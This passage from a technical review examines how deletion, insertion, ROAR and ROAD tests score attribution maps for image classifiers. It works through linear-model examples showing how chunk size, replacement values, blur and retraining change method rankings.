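**Chunk size** determines how many times the network must run and how much of the ranking the test can detect. At one pixel per step, a 224 by 224 image would need 50,176 runs per curve. Englebert and colleagues used 224 steps of 224 pixels. If the output falls steadily from 1 to 0, the area computed from 224 steps is within about 0.002 of its exact value. Very large chunks cause larger errors. Removing two features at a time from the linear model changes the deletion scores from 0.364 and 0.636 to 0.402 and 0.598, because the order within a pair no longer affects them.

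Methods in the same comparison also need to use the same chunks. *Explainable artificial intelligence in deep learning–based detection of aortic elongation* describes a test on 70 chest X-rays that set single pixels to zero for Grad-CAM but whole segments for LIME, which scores image segments. Counting steps on the horizontal axis favors LIME because each of its steps removes more of the image. Plotting against the fraction of pixels removed corrects this, although blacking out a connected segment may still affect a network differently from blacking out the same number of scattered pixels.

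**Probabilities and logits** can give different curves for the same removals. Suppose a network with two classes has a logit for "dog" that is 10 higher than the one for "cat", and that removing pixels steadily reduces this lead to zero. When the lead has fallen to 5, the probability of "dog" has only fallen from 0.99995 to 0.993. When the network is this confident, the order in which pixels are removed barely affects a score based on probability. Logits avoid this problem, but they generally don't end at zero, so dividing by the original output makes little sense. Hama and colleagues instead measure the area between the curve and a straight line joining its endpoints. Classification accuracy, which *TimeREISE* (2022) uses for time series, is cruder than either, since a removal affects the score only if it changes whether the prediction is correct.

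**The choice of class** to track matters mainly when the network is wrong. Bach et al. tracked the true class in their main experiment, while Samek et al. and Petsiuk et al. tracked the predicted class. If a network gives the true class a probability of only 0.05, the deletion curve starts at 0.05, and almost any map will get an excellent score. Tracking the predicted class avoids this problem and requires no labels.

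Confidence also makes raw scores hard to compare between networks. In the results of Petsiuk and colleagues, insertion scores are better on ResNet50 than on VGG16, but all four methods have better deletion scores on VGG16 (for Grad-CAM, 0.109 against 0.123). They write that the values are better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier, which fits only the insertion scores. The rankings probably differ between the tests because a more confident network has higher curves in both. Normalising would partly correct this.

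**Stopping early** can reverse the ranking of two maps. Samek and colleagues stopped after removing 15.7% of the image because they did not care about the order of irrelevant regions. Suppose the output falls in straight lines as pixels are removed. With map A, it falls from 1 to 0.6 over the first 30% of pixels and reaches 0 at the end. With map B, it falls from 1 to 0.8 over the first 30% and reaches 0 at 40%. A lower average is better, so A scores better over the first 30% (0.8 against 0.9), but B scores better over the full curve (0.31 against 0.45). The early part is more useful to someone who will only look at the brightest pixels of a heatmap.

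AOPC also depends on the length of the curve. *Convolutional Neural Network Interpretability with General Pattern Theory* (2021) reports that AOPC rose for the first 10 to 20 removals and then fell, and attributes the fall to less important pixels diluting the average. This explanation seems incomplete, because each term compares the output for the altered image with the output for the intact one. If earlier removals stay in place, the average can fall only if the output partly recovers. In such a case, it would be better to look at the curve itself.

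### Sharp maps and coarse maps

Blurring a map changes both scores, usually in opposite directions. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, scored their own maps with different amounts of Gaussian blur:

| Width of blur (σ) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
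| 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 5.0 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

Without blur, these maps had the best deletion score in the comparison, ahead of Grad-CAM at 0.11, but Grad-CAM had a much higher insertion score, 0.64. With the widest blur, the two methods scored nearly the same on both tests, so much of the original difference came from resolution. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports the same trade-off for a method that scores grid cells. Coarser grids improved insertion, while sharper maps did better on deletion.

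Englebert and colleagues found that gradient × input and integrated gradients did well on deletion and very poorly on insertion. They conclude that the pixels these methods mark are not sufficient to explain the prediction. One plausible reason for the difference is that a few scattered changes can disrupt a network, while a few scattered pixels on an empty background don't form anything recognisable.

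But a sharp map can still get a poor deletion score. In Elliott and colleagues' comparison, the plain gradient did worse than Grad-CAM on both tests, with scores of 0.19 and 0.51. For time series, *TimeREISE* even describes noisy gradient maps as better suited to insertion. One precaution is to blur every map by the same range of widths and report all the scores. If two methods swap ranks as the blur changes, the test has mostly compared their resolutions.

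*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because it starts from the real input, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. This argument is good at the beginning of the deletion curve, but by the end the input is as empty as the one insertion starts from.

### When the two scores carry the same information

Møller and colleagues show that the insertion score equals one minus the deletion score if both tests use the same replacement value. This would make one of the tests redundant, but the result depends on how they define deletion.

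Let v(S) be the output when the features in set S keep their values and all others have the replacement value. After k steps of insertion, the output is v(top k), where top k is the set of the k most relevant features. Møller and colleagues describe deletion as removing features in order of decreasing relevance, but their formula for d features, 1 − v(top d − i) after i steps, removes the least relevant first. This test uses the same altered inputs as insertion in reverse order, so by definition the deletion score equals one minus the insertion score, apart from a negligible difference at the endpoints.

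The usual deletion test removes the most relevant elements first, so after k steps the output is v(bottom d − k). The insertion test uses different inputs. In an additive model, the two normalised scores still add up to 1 if the fully replaced input has an output of zero, because each element contributes to exactly one of the two curves at every step. This is why the linear model's scores, 0.364 and 0.636, add up to 1.

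Interactions break this link. The model f = x₁ × x₂ + 0.6 × x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1) has an output of 1.6. With zero as the replacement value, the normalised scores are:

| Order | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.292 | 0.292 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.375 | 0.417 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.417 | 0.375 |

Features 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so these three rows cover all six orders. The order 1, 3, 2 has the best deletion score and the worst insertion score. Removing feature 1 immediately eliminates the product, but restoring it has no effect until feature 2 is also restored. So even with a single replacement value, the deletion and insertion scores can contain different information.

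The example also shows that a ranking cannot always give the best set of every size. Here the best single feature to keep is 3, but the best pair is 1 and 2. Møller and colleagues prove that the order with the highest insertion score gives the best set of every size if each best set contains the next smaller one. They concede that this condition is arguably unrealistic for many models, but argue that anyone who shows a single map implicitly assumes it.

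### Training a network on the score

If the insertion score measures what we want from a map, we could also optimise it directly. Møller and colleagues do this in their method, Ra-NEM. They leave the network under study unchanged and train a masking network that takes its internal activations as input and outputs a score for every pixel. At each training step they choose a random number k, keep the k highest-scoring pixels, replace the rest, and update the masking network to raise the probability that the first network assigns to its originally predicted class. The insertion score is the average of this probability over all k, so choosing k at random gives an unbiased estimate of it.

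Selecting the top k pixels is all-or-nothing, so it has no useful gradient. Ra-NEM adds random noise to the scores before sorting them, so the selected pixels vary. In the backward pass, it treats the hard cut-off as a smooth curve centred on the k-th score. Training used 10,000 ImageNet images with six values of k per image, replaced pixels with zeros, blur or noise, and took about 12 minutes for ResNet50. Generating a new map then takes about 0.004 seconds, compared with 13 seconds for RISE.

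The researchers tested the method on 1,000 other images, setting pixels to zero for deletion and starting from a blurred image for insertion. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score for five of the nine methods. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM, and ViT is a vision transformer.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
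| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 | 0.390 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |
| Saliency | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 | 0.294 |

Ra-NEM came first on three networks but fifth on VGG16. On ResNet50, its lead over RISE was smaller in five further training runs, which scored between 0.581 and 0.602, than in the reported run, which scored 0.607. One comparison in the paper also exaggerates Ra-NEM's lead over gradient methods on ResNet50, because it compares the 0.607 with averages over four networks for saliency (0.294) and integrated gradients (0.374). Their ResNet50 scores are 0.396 and 0.397. In a separate comparison on ConvNeXt, Ra-NEM scored highest, followed by RISE and then integrated gradients, with each of three replacement values (noise, zeros and blur). RISE is behind integrated gradients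 in the table, where deletion uses zeros and insertion uses blur.

Before Ra-NEM, *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) also optimised evaluation metrics directly. It argues that every such metric has a search procedure that finds the best explanation for it, so the metric also defines an explanation. The paper used beam search, which extends several promising partial solutions at once, to optimise two metrics closely related to deletion and insertion. The resulting explanations matched or outperformed those from existing methods in a range of evaluations.

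A high score on new images shows that Ra-NEM can find pixels that are enough to preserve a prediction, which is a reasonable goal if that is all a user wants to know. The score is much weaker evidence that the network relied on those pixels in the intact photograph, because training rewards any selection that produces the right class, including one whose shape creates new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects, and partly for that reason they built RISE's masks from a coarse grid, whereas Ra-NEM selects individual pixels. For a photograph of a hammer, Ra-NEM's map marks the shaft and the outline of the head, which Møller and colleagues take as a sign that most of the head is not needed. The network may also classify the masked image as a hammer because an outline on an empty background resembles a drawing of one.

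Some other results make the simplest kinds of overfitting unlikely. A version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt when tested with zeros and blur, almost the same as the 0.468 for the version trained with all three. Ra-NEM therefore doesn't depend on having seen the replacement values used in the test. But an outline would remain visible against black, blur or noise, so this result doesn't settle the question about the hammer. Blacking out 16.8% of the pixels in Ra-NEM's order was enough to change ResNet50's prediction, against 24.2% for RISE, but this is another removal test, so it doesn't settle the question either. A test with planted evidence could help, but Møller and colleagues didn't include one.

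## Choosing what replaces the removed input

Most image networks need a number for every pixel, so an evaluator who removes a pixel has to write something else in its place. Zero, the average colour, a blurred copy and random noise are all common choices, but none of them simply means "missing". *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a model that assesses patients partly by their blood sugar. If an evaluator sets this feature to 0, the input describes a patient with a fatal blood sugar level rather than one whose measurement is missing.

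Papers that define the deletion score in the same way may still replace removed pixels differently. *Making Sense of Dependence* sets them to zero, while *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) draws their values from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Deletion scores from these two papers aren't comparable, even for the same network and images.

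### How the winner changes

In a linear model, replacing xᵢ with rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ). With zeros, the drop is wᵢxᵢ, which equals gradient × input, so that method got the best possible deletion score in the four-feature example. Another common replacement is the mean, which depends on the data set. The table uses the mean from the first section, (4, 1, 1, 0.25), and the mean of a second data set, (4.5, 0, 1, 0). The scores are not divided by the original output of 2.3, because the curves no longer end at zero.

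| Replacement | Drop for features 1 to 4 | Gradient × input order | Gradient order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.84 | 1.46 | 1.15 |
| First mean | 0.2, 0, 0.3, 0 | 1.94 | 2.16 | 2.05 |
| Second mean | 0.1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.81 | 1.69 | 1.75 |

With the second mean, the outputs are 2.3, 2.2, 1.9, 1.4 and 1.2 in gradient × input order, and 2.3, 2.1, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.2 in gradient order. A lower score is better, so the gradient now scores better than gradient × input, which does worse than random, even though the model, the input and both maps are unchanged. Feature 1's value of 5 contributes a lot compared with zero, but it is close to the average of 4.5, so replacing it with that average barely changes the output. The insertion scores reverse too, so running both tests would not reveal the problem.

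Trained networks show similar reversals. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, computed deletion scores for a small network that reads MNIST digits. They compared saliency, LRP and KernelSHAP, which estimates contributions from many partly replaced copies of the input. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
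| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |

LRP ranks last when noise replaces the pixels and first when blur replaces them. Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched 18 combinations of settings (three chunk sizes, three replacements, and maps with or without normalisation), all based on common practice. On a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. On ImageNet, saliency ranked first whichever method they tried to favour, so some results are harder to manipulate than others.

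They suggest ranking the methods under every combination and averaging the ranks. With their standard settings, which use noise, saliency ranked first on three of the four data sets, but it had the worst average rank over all settings. A reader who saw only the results for the standard settings would probably have picked a different method from one who saw the results for all 18 settings.

### Eleven replacements on two networks

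Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, ran a broader test. They computed deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet50. They used 11 replacements in all:

- **Single colours:** zero, a random colour, the mean or median colour of the data set, or the average colour of the photograph.
- **Noise:** random values from a uniform or a normal distribution.
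- **Shuffled pixels:** pixels moved around within a small area or across the whole photograph.
- **Scrambled frequencies:** a version of the photograph with either the strengths or the positions of its wave patterns shuffled.

The deletion ranking changed so much depending on what replaced the removed input that they consider it unreliable for comparing methods. The ranking was just as unstable on a vision transformer, which they tested with nine replacements and 6,000 maps.

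Insertion rankings were much more stable on the ResNet50, over 14,000 maps, and somewhat less stable on the transformer. Picard and colleagues argue that this stability is a poor reason to prefer insertion, because it comes from testing the network on images unlike its training data. About 80% of the insertion score comes from steps at which the image is out-of-distribution, whereas about 80% of the deletion score comes from steps at which it is still fairly close to the training data. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement values, and the methods that do best are those that make it resemble the training data in the fewest steps. How quickly a method does this may depend little on what fills the rest of the image. The same effect could help explain why coarse maps, which restore whole patches at once, did well on insertion in the previous section.

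The 80% figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they partly follow from the shapes of the curves. With a good map, the deletion curve drops early, so most of its area comes from nearly intact images. The insertion curve rises early, so it gains area while much of the image is still missing. A ranking also depends on where two methods' curves differ, which may not be where each curve has most of its area. The finding is a good reason to be cautious about insertion, but it doesn't show that the insertion rankings are wrong. It also doesn't make deletion trustworthy, because deletion still gives contradictory rankings even though it uses more natural images.

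### Two propositions and a sign error

Picard and colleagues also try to prove that the problem is fundamental, using a linear model f(x) = w·x + b with any weights. They state two propositions:

1. If removal sets a feature to zero, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE minimise the deletion score.
2. If removal adds noise to a feature, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, saliency and SmoothGrad minimise the (expected) deletion score.

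They add that the same methods are optimal for insertion. In their proofs, saliency is the signed gradient, so its score for feature i is wᵢ.

The proposition about zeros is correct if integrated gradients starts from a reference input of zeros. Occlusion and integrated gradients then both give each feature a score of wᵢxᵢ. (The appendix gives half this value for integrated gradients, which would break completeness but doesn't affect the order.) RISE gives half of wᵢxᵢ plus the same constant for every feature. All four methods therefore remove the features in the order that lowers the output fastest.

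The proposition about noise has the wrong sign. Noise between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so adding it to feature i changes the output by +0.5wᵢ on average. "Removing" a feature with a large positive weight therefore raises the output, and the order that minimises the deletion score starts with the smallest weights. In the four-feature model, the expected outputs in gradient order are 2.3, 2.7, 2.95, 3.1 and 3.2, which gives a score of 2.875, the worst possible. The reverse order, which gradient × input happens to produce here, gives the best possible score, 2.625.

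The error is in the last step of the proof. The sum to be minimised gives the largest coefficients to the features removed first, so it is smallest when features are removed in order of increasing weight. The paper concludes the opposite. The claim would be true if removal subtracted the noise. With noise centred on zero, all orders would tie on average.

The experiments also don't match the analysis, because they overwrite pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. For a linear model, overwriting pixel i with uniform noise lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5) on average, the same as filling it with mid-grey. The best map would then be integrated gradients with a mid-grey reference, not saliency or gradient × input. The paper's broader claim still holds, because the best order follows wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ) and so depends on the replacement rᵢ.

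### Removing information without leaving the training data

According to Picard and colleagues, a good replacement removes the information in a region without making the image too unlike the training data. They measure removal by the average size of the network's logits as the replacement covers more of the image, where lower values indicate that less information is left. They measure how unusual an image is by its distance from the nearest training image, computed from the network's internal activations instead of from pixels. Among the existing replacements, those that removed more information also moved the images further from the training data.

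*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) reports experiments that divided photographs into segments and covered more and more of them. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the network than using one colour for all segments, because the averages form a rough mosaic of the original. The difference grew as the segments got smaller. A light blur presumably has the same weakness.

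Replacing pixels with a solid colour removes more information, but the colour isn't necessarily neutral to the network. When Picard and colleagues gave a ResNet50 images made up only of replacement values, it confidently predicted a class for most of them. Deletion curves end with such images and insertion curves start with them, and they should contain no evidence for any class.

The two measures may overlap, however. Logits can fall because the information is gone or because an out-of-distribution input disrupts the network. In the second case, a replacement would count as good at removing information because it is out-of-distribution, which could explain some of the apparent trade-off.

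The replacement that Picard and colleagues propose is an image computed separately for each network. Any image can be broken down into wave patterns, each with a strength and a phase (its position). They fix the strengths r at the average for the data set, so that the image has roughly the texture of a photograph, and search for the phases φ that minimise

‖ h( F⁻¹( r·exp(iφ) ) ) ‖²

Here F⁻¹ turns the wave patterns back into an image, and h gives the activations that the network passes to its final layer. If the search succeeds, these activations are close to zero and the final layer outputs little more than its constant terms. The resulting images look very different from one network to another, which supports the view that no single image is empty for all of them.

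The new replacement balances removal and naturalness better than the older ones. This is encouraging, but it partly follows from the method's design, because minimising the activations also pulls the logits towards constants. The method also makes the complete image neutral, but a deletion test pastes pieces of that image next to pieces of a photograph, and those pieces may not be neutral. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the search may miss the best image. A better balance on these two measures also doesn't show that the resulting rankings are more accurate. Checking that would require a test where the right map is known.

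A generative model was not used to fill the gap to match the rest of the photograph, because it could restore the evidence that had been removed. If a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it, such a model would fill the removed area with snow again, and the network would still have the cue it relies on.

### When the reference input matches the replacement

Integrated gradients already contains a choice much like the replacement value, namely its reference input r. In a linear model, its score for feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is exactly the drop in output when a deletion test replaces the feature with rᵢ. If the test uses the same values as the method, the map has to get the best possible score. The next table gives deletion scores in the four-feature model for integrated gradients with three references, averaging over both orders where features tie:

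| Reference input | Replaced with zero | Replaced with first mean | Replaced with second mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.84 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| First mean | 0.98 | 1.91 | 1.80 |
| Second mean | 1.29 | 2.09 | 1.59 |

The matching reference scores best in every column, so an evaluator who ran only one of these tests to find the best reference would get back the value that the test used. The result is fair in the sense that the map explains the same difference from r that the test measures, but it gives no reason to prefer one r over another. It also puts methods without a reference input, such as Grad-CAM, at a disadvantage.

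In deep networks, matching the attribution method's reference to the test's replacement pixels no longer guarantees the best score, but it still seems to help. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports tests of several references on 1,000 photographs that an Inception network had classified correctly. References drawn from training images or uniform noise did better than most others. A blurred reference did as well as these when the test replaced pixels with equally blurred ones. The article leaves for future work whether the noise reference would also do better in a test that replaces pixels with noise.

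Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured the advantage directly, though for Shapley values rather than a gradient method. A Shapley value is the average effect of adding a feature, over all possible orders of adding the features, so computing it also requires a replacement for those not yet added. On a scale where random maps score 0 and a perfect map scores 1, the replacement that matched the test's came first in three of four tests and was 0.0015 behind first place in the other. The worst mismatch lowered the score by 0.036 to 0.072. In the test that filled gaps based on the surrounding pixels, it lowered the score from 0.47 to 0.40, but Shapley values still scored higher than LRP, which got 0.35.

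Matching the replacement to the reference can also hide a mistake. With a black reference, integrated gradients misses black regions that are important to the network. If the replacement is also black, deleting those regions changes nothing, which seems to confirm that they are irrelevant.

The choice of reference matters in medicine, where the absence of a signal can be the symptom. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pressure recordings from the oesophagus, in which low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are missing. With a reference of zeros, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is close to zero in the region that shows the disease.

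One paper proposes using a healthy version of the same patient's scan or recording as the reference. This version should look real, stay close to the original, and contain little that the network detects as evidence of the disease. The paper tests references from two kinds of generative model on pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans. Compared with a reference of zeros, the best healthy reference reduced the share of the map outside the regions marked as diseased from 0.85 to 0.72 on the recordings, from 0.92 to 0.85 on the X-rays and from 0.65 to 0.60 on the brain scans.

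These improvements don't necessarily mean the maps are more faithful. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero wherever the healthy version is identical to the scan, so the map partly reflects where the generative model made changes. If a network recognised a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it, and the healthy version still contained the tube, the map would not show the tube. This risk is greater with one of the two generative models, which produces the healthy scan without using the network.

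Geiger and colleagues also ran removal tests with three replacements:

- the average value of the scan
- the midpoint between its lowest and highest values
- the average of all healthy training scans at each pixel

The results varied with the replacement, and no clear criterion for choosing one emerged. A medically sensible replacement, such as the average healthy scan, doesn't solve this problem, because that scan resembles the healthy references and might favour them.

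As a control, they took the map with a reference of zeros and erased everything outside the marked region. They expected this map to do well, but it was not consistently among the best. They concluded that removal tests did not meaningfully measure map quality in their setting. The control supports this conclusion less strongly than the dependence on the replacement does. As they acknowledge, the network may use information outside the marked region, in which case the erased map should score worse.

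### Combining both removal orders

Blücher and colleagues looked for a score that depends less on the replacement. They ranked six attribution methods and a random control on 100 ImageNet photographs, using 40 setups (five replacements, four segment counts and two networks). Removing the most relevant segments first led to 17 different rankings, and removing the least relevant first led to 23. For example, integrated gradients ranked above LRP and saliency when patches from other training photographs replaced the most relevant segments, but below both when a diffusion model filled them in.

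They explain this using R, the area under the curve when segments are replaced in random order, on a scale from 0 to 1. If R is 0.2, the network stops recognising the object after a few segments are replaced, whichever they are. Even a perfect map can then improve on random by at most 0.2 when the most relevant segments go first, but by up to 0.8 when the least relevant go first. If R is 0.8, the two limits swap. Each test therefore separates methods well only for some choices of replacement.

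The combined score, symmetric relevance gain (SRG), adds the two improvements over random. If D is the area when the most relevant segments go first and L the area when the least relevant go first, then

SRG = (R − D) + (L − R) = L − D

The random score cancels out of SRG. When both tests use the same replacement, L equals the insertion score, so SRG is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

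This difference produced only seven distinct rankings over the 40 setups, and these varied only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The scores also became more stable. LRP's SRG score had a variance of 0.0005 over all setups, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the two separate improvements.

A random map's insertion and deletion scores cancel only if both tests use the same replacement. Møller and colleagues subtract a deletion score computed with zeros from an insertion score computed with blur, because they know results are sensitive to this choice. The lack of cancellation doesn't change the order of the methods on one network, but a random map no longer scores zero. If its score R were 0.5 with blur and 0.2 with zeros, the difference would be 0.3. Without the random scores, we can't tell how much of a result such as 0.494 is due to the map being evaluated.

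R is also useful on its own, because it shows how a particular network responds to a particular replacement. Blücher and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks that had been trained differently. The one trained with heavily altered images still recognised photographs with large parts replaced by the average colour, whereas the other lost confidence much sooner. R varied more with the type of replacement than with the number of segments, their shape or the network.

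SRG can't determine which replacement should represent a missing input, though, because its ranking of attribution methods also depends on the replacement. In the linear model, with zeros as the replacement, gradient × input has an SRG of 0.625 and the gradient has −0.625. With the second mean, they have −0.125 and 0.125, so the ranking reverses, just as it did for deletion alone. Combining the two removal orders doesn't help because they contain the same information in an additive model.

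Picard and colleagues tested SRG with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods, and found that the ranking still depended on the replacement. They describe SRG as no more stable than deletion and insertion, which is a little odd given how stable they found insertion on the same type of network. They attribute the difference from the earlier result to that study's lack of replacements that remove much information. This seems incomplete because the earlier study included patches from other photographs, which made the network's confidence fall steeply. The number of methods may also matter, since with 12 instead of 6, more of them will have similar scores and swap places easily.

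The two studies agree that a single replacement isn't enough for a ranking. Evaluators can avoid picking a fixed value by retraining the network, filling gaps realistically or leaving out parts of the input, but these approaches have their own problems. Those who use fixed values should choose several before seeing any results, including at least one that no method in the comparison uses as its reference input. They should then publish the scores for each value and the random score. If one method wins with all of them, the choice of replacement probably isn't the reason. If the winner changes, averaging the scores would hide the most useful finding, which is that the methods measure different effects of removing part of the input from the network.

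## Retraining and other ways to keep test inputs realistic

In a deletion test, the output can fall because the deleted pixels contained evidence, but also because the altered image is unlike the network's training images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and a ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of what a network needs to classify the photographs was still in them.

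### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute a map for every training and test image with the original network.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, for example the top 10%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Do this five times and average the results.
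4. Repeat for larger shares of pixels, up to 90%, and for random orderings.

A map is considered better if accuracy is lower after removing the features it ranks highest. An experiment with artificial data shows why retraining the model after removal can help. Only 4 of the 16 features carried information, and the researchers deliberately ranked these four last. Accuracy still fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 useless features were gone.

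Retraining takes a great deal of computation. The study covered 18 rankings on three data sets, which required 540 altered data sets and 2,700 training runs, five for each altered set. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) gives the number of runs as its reason for using CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images, instead of ImageNet.

The 540 data sets include a reversed test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest. These are some of the accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent:

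| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad with squared derivatives | 11.09 | 63.25 |

The paper became known for the first column, in which three popular methods do worse than random and squared SmoothGrad does far better. The second column nearly reverses the order of the methods. Hooker and colleagues put it in their supplement because it separates the methods less clearly. It does, but the change of order is hard to ignore. Removing the top 90% of a ranking leaves its bottom 10%, so for integrated gradients, a new network learned more from either the top tenth or the bottom tenth of the ranked pixels than from a random tenth.

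### Evidence that stays in the image

One reason is that ROAR removes pixels with large negative scores last. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that these pixels often carry a lot of information about the class. Suppose a network distinguishes only huskies from wolves, and pointed ears raise the logit for "husky" by 1 and the logit for "wolf" by 2. The ears then lower the probability of "husky", so a correct map of that probability gives them a negative score. ROAR leaves them in the image, and the new network can learn from them. Hooker and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Squaring the scores moves negative pixels up the ranking, and it made the ordinary methods slightly better than random. However, this explanation doesn't account for the enormous lead of squared SmoothGrad.

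The more basic objection is that ROAR measures the accuracy of a different network. In the earlier example of the collapsed lung, a faithful map marks the treatment tube, and ROAR removes it from every scan. The new network then learns to use the lung instead, its accuracy hardly drops, and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the redundant features. They argue that when accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network.

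Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked pixels, as in the second column above, and adjusting the original network instead of training a new one. Their fastest version updates only the final layer. Using 10% of the training data and 10% of the usual number of passes makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining. The frozen layers also can't learn to detect evidence that they previously ignored. A companion test removes pixels according to the absolute value of their scores.

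Integrated gradients did better than SmoothGrad and the plain gradient on three small data sets. On ImageNet with a ResNet50, a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad did best, but with a Swin transformer, integrated gradients did no better than random. Cai and colleagues suspect that opposing effects cancel along the straight path from the reference input. For example, for f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with a reference of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero, although setting either one to zero changes the output from 0 to 1.

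These rankings call for some caution. Theory led Cai and colleagues to expect integrated gradients to rank first, and they took this result as a sign that their test works, so it can't also be independent evidence for the method. They also replaced pixels with the values that integrated gradients used as its reference input, which probably gave the method an advantage.

### When the mask gives away the class

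Even after every informative pixel is removed, the shape of the hole can reveal the answer. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that classifies whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object. Once the object is removed, a retrained network can classify the picture by which side the hole is on, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR penalises the map.

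To see how much this matters, they trained a network on the masks alone, which show where pixels are missing but contain no colours. On CIFAR-10 it reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, against 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. Such leakage could also help explain the table above, because it raises accuracy whether the test removes the marked pixels or keeps them.

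The leak depends on the network being able to tell which pixels are missing, and a single fill colour makes that easy. Rong and colleagues therefore estimate each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

x = (1/6) × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + (1/12) × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the computer solves all their equations together. Adding a little random noise keeps the network from recognising the exact averages.

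This fill made the results much more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods twice, removing the most relevant pixels first and then the least relevant first. With a fixed colour and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With the new fill, it was 0.61. Retraining also made much less difference. The correlation between rankings with and without it rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and named the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias). Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 with ROAR.

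ROAD has an advantage over ROAR because it tests the original network, but its rankings can be consistent and still wrong. Averaging neighbouring pixels preserves some of the removed information, the trade-off that Picard and colleagues measured, and fills a large hole with a smooth blob that no photograph would contain.

### Compact masks and scattered masks

A comparison by Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, casts doubt on the claim that a fall in accuracy after retraining at least identifies pixels the original network used. They removed pixels from photographs of birds in two ways, neither of which involved a network or a map, and then retrained:

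| Share removed | Scattered random pixels | One random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can largely reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours, but not the contents of a large rectangle. A map that marks compact areas therefore has an advantage in ROAR even if it contains no information about the network.

Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps. Blurring lowered the accuracy, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Without blurring, differences in mask smoothness accounted for 82 to 95% of the variation in the methods' ROAR results. They also constructed a two-pixel example in which the label always equals the first pixel. A map that ranks this pixel first for every network gets the best possible ROAR score but contains no information about any of the networks.

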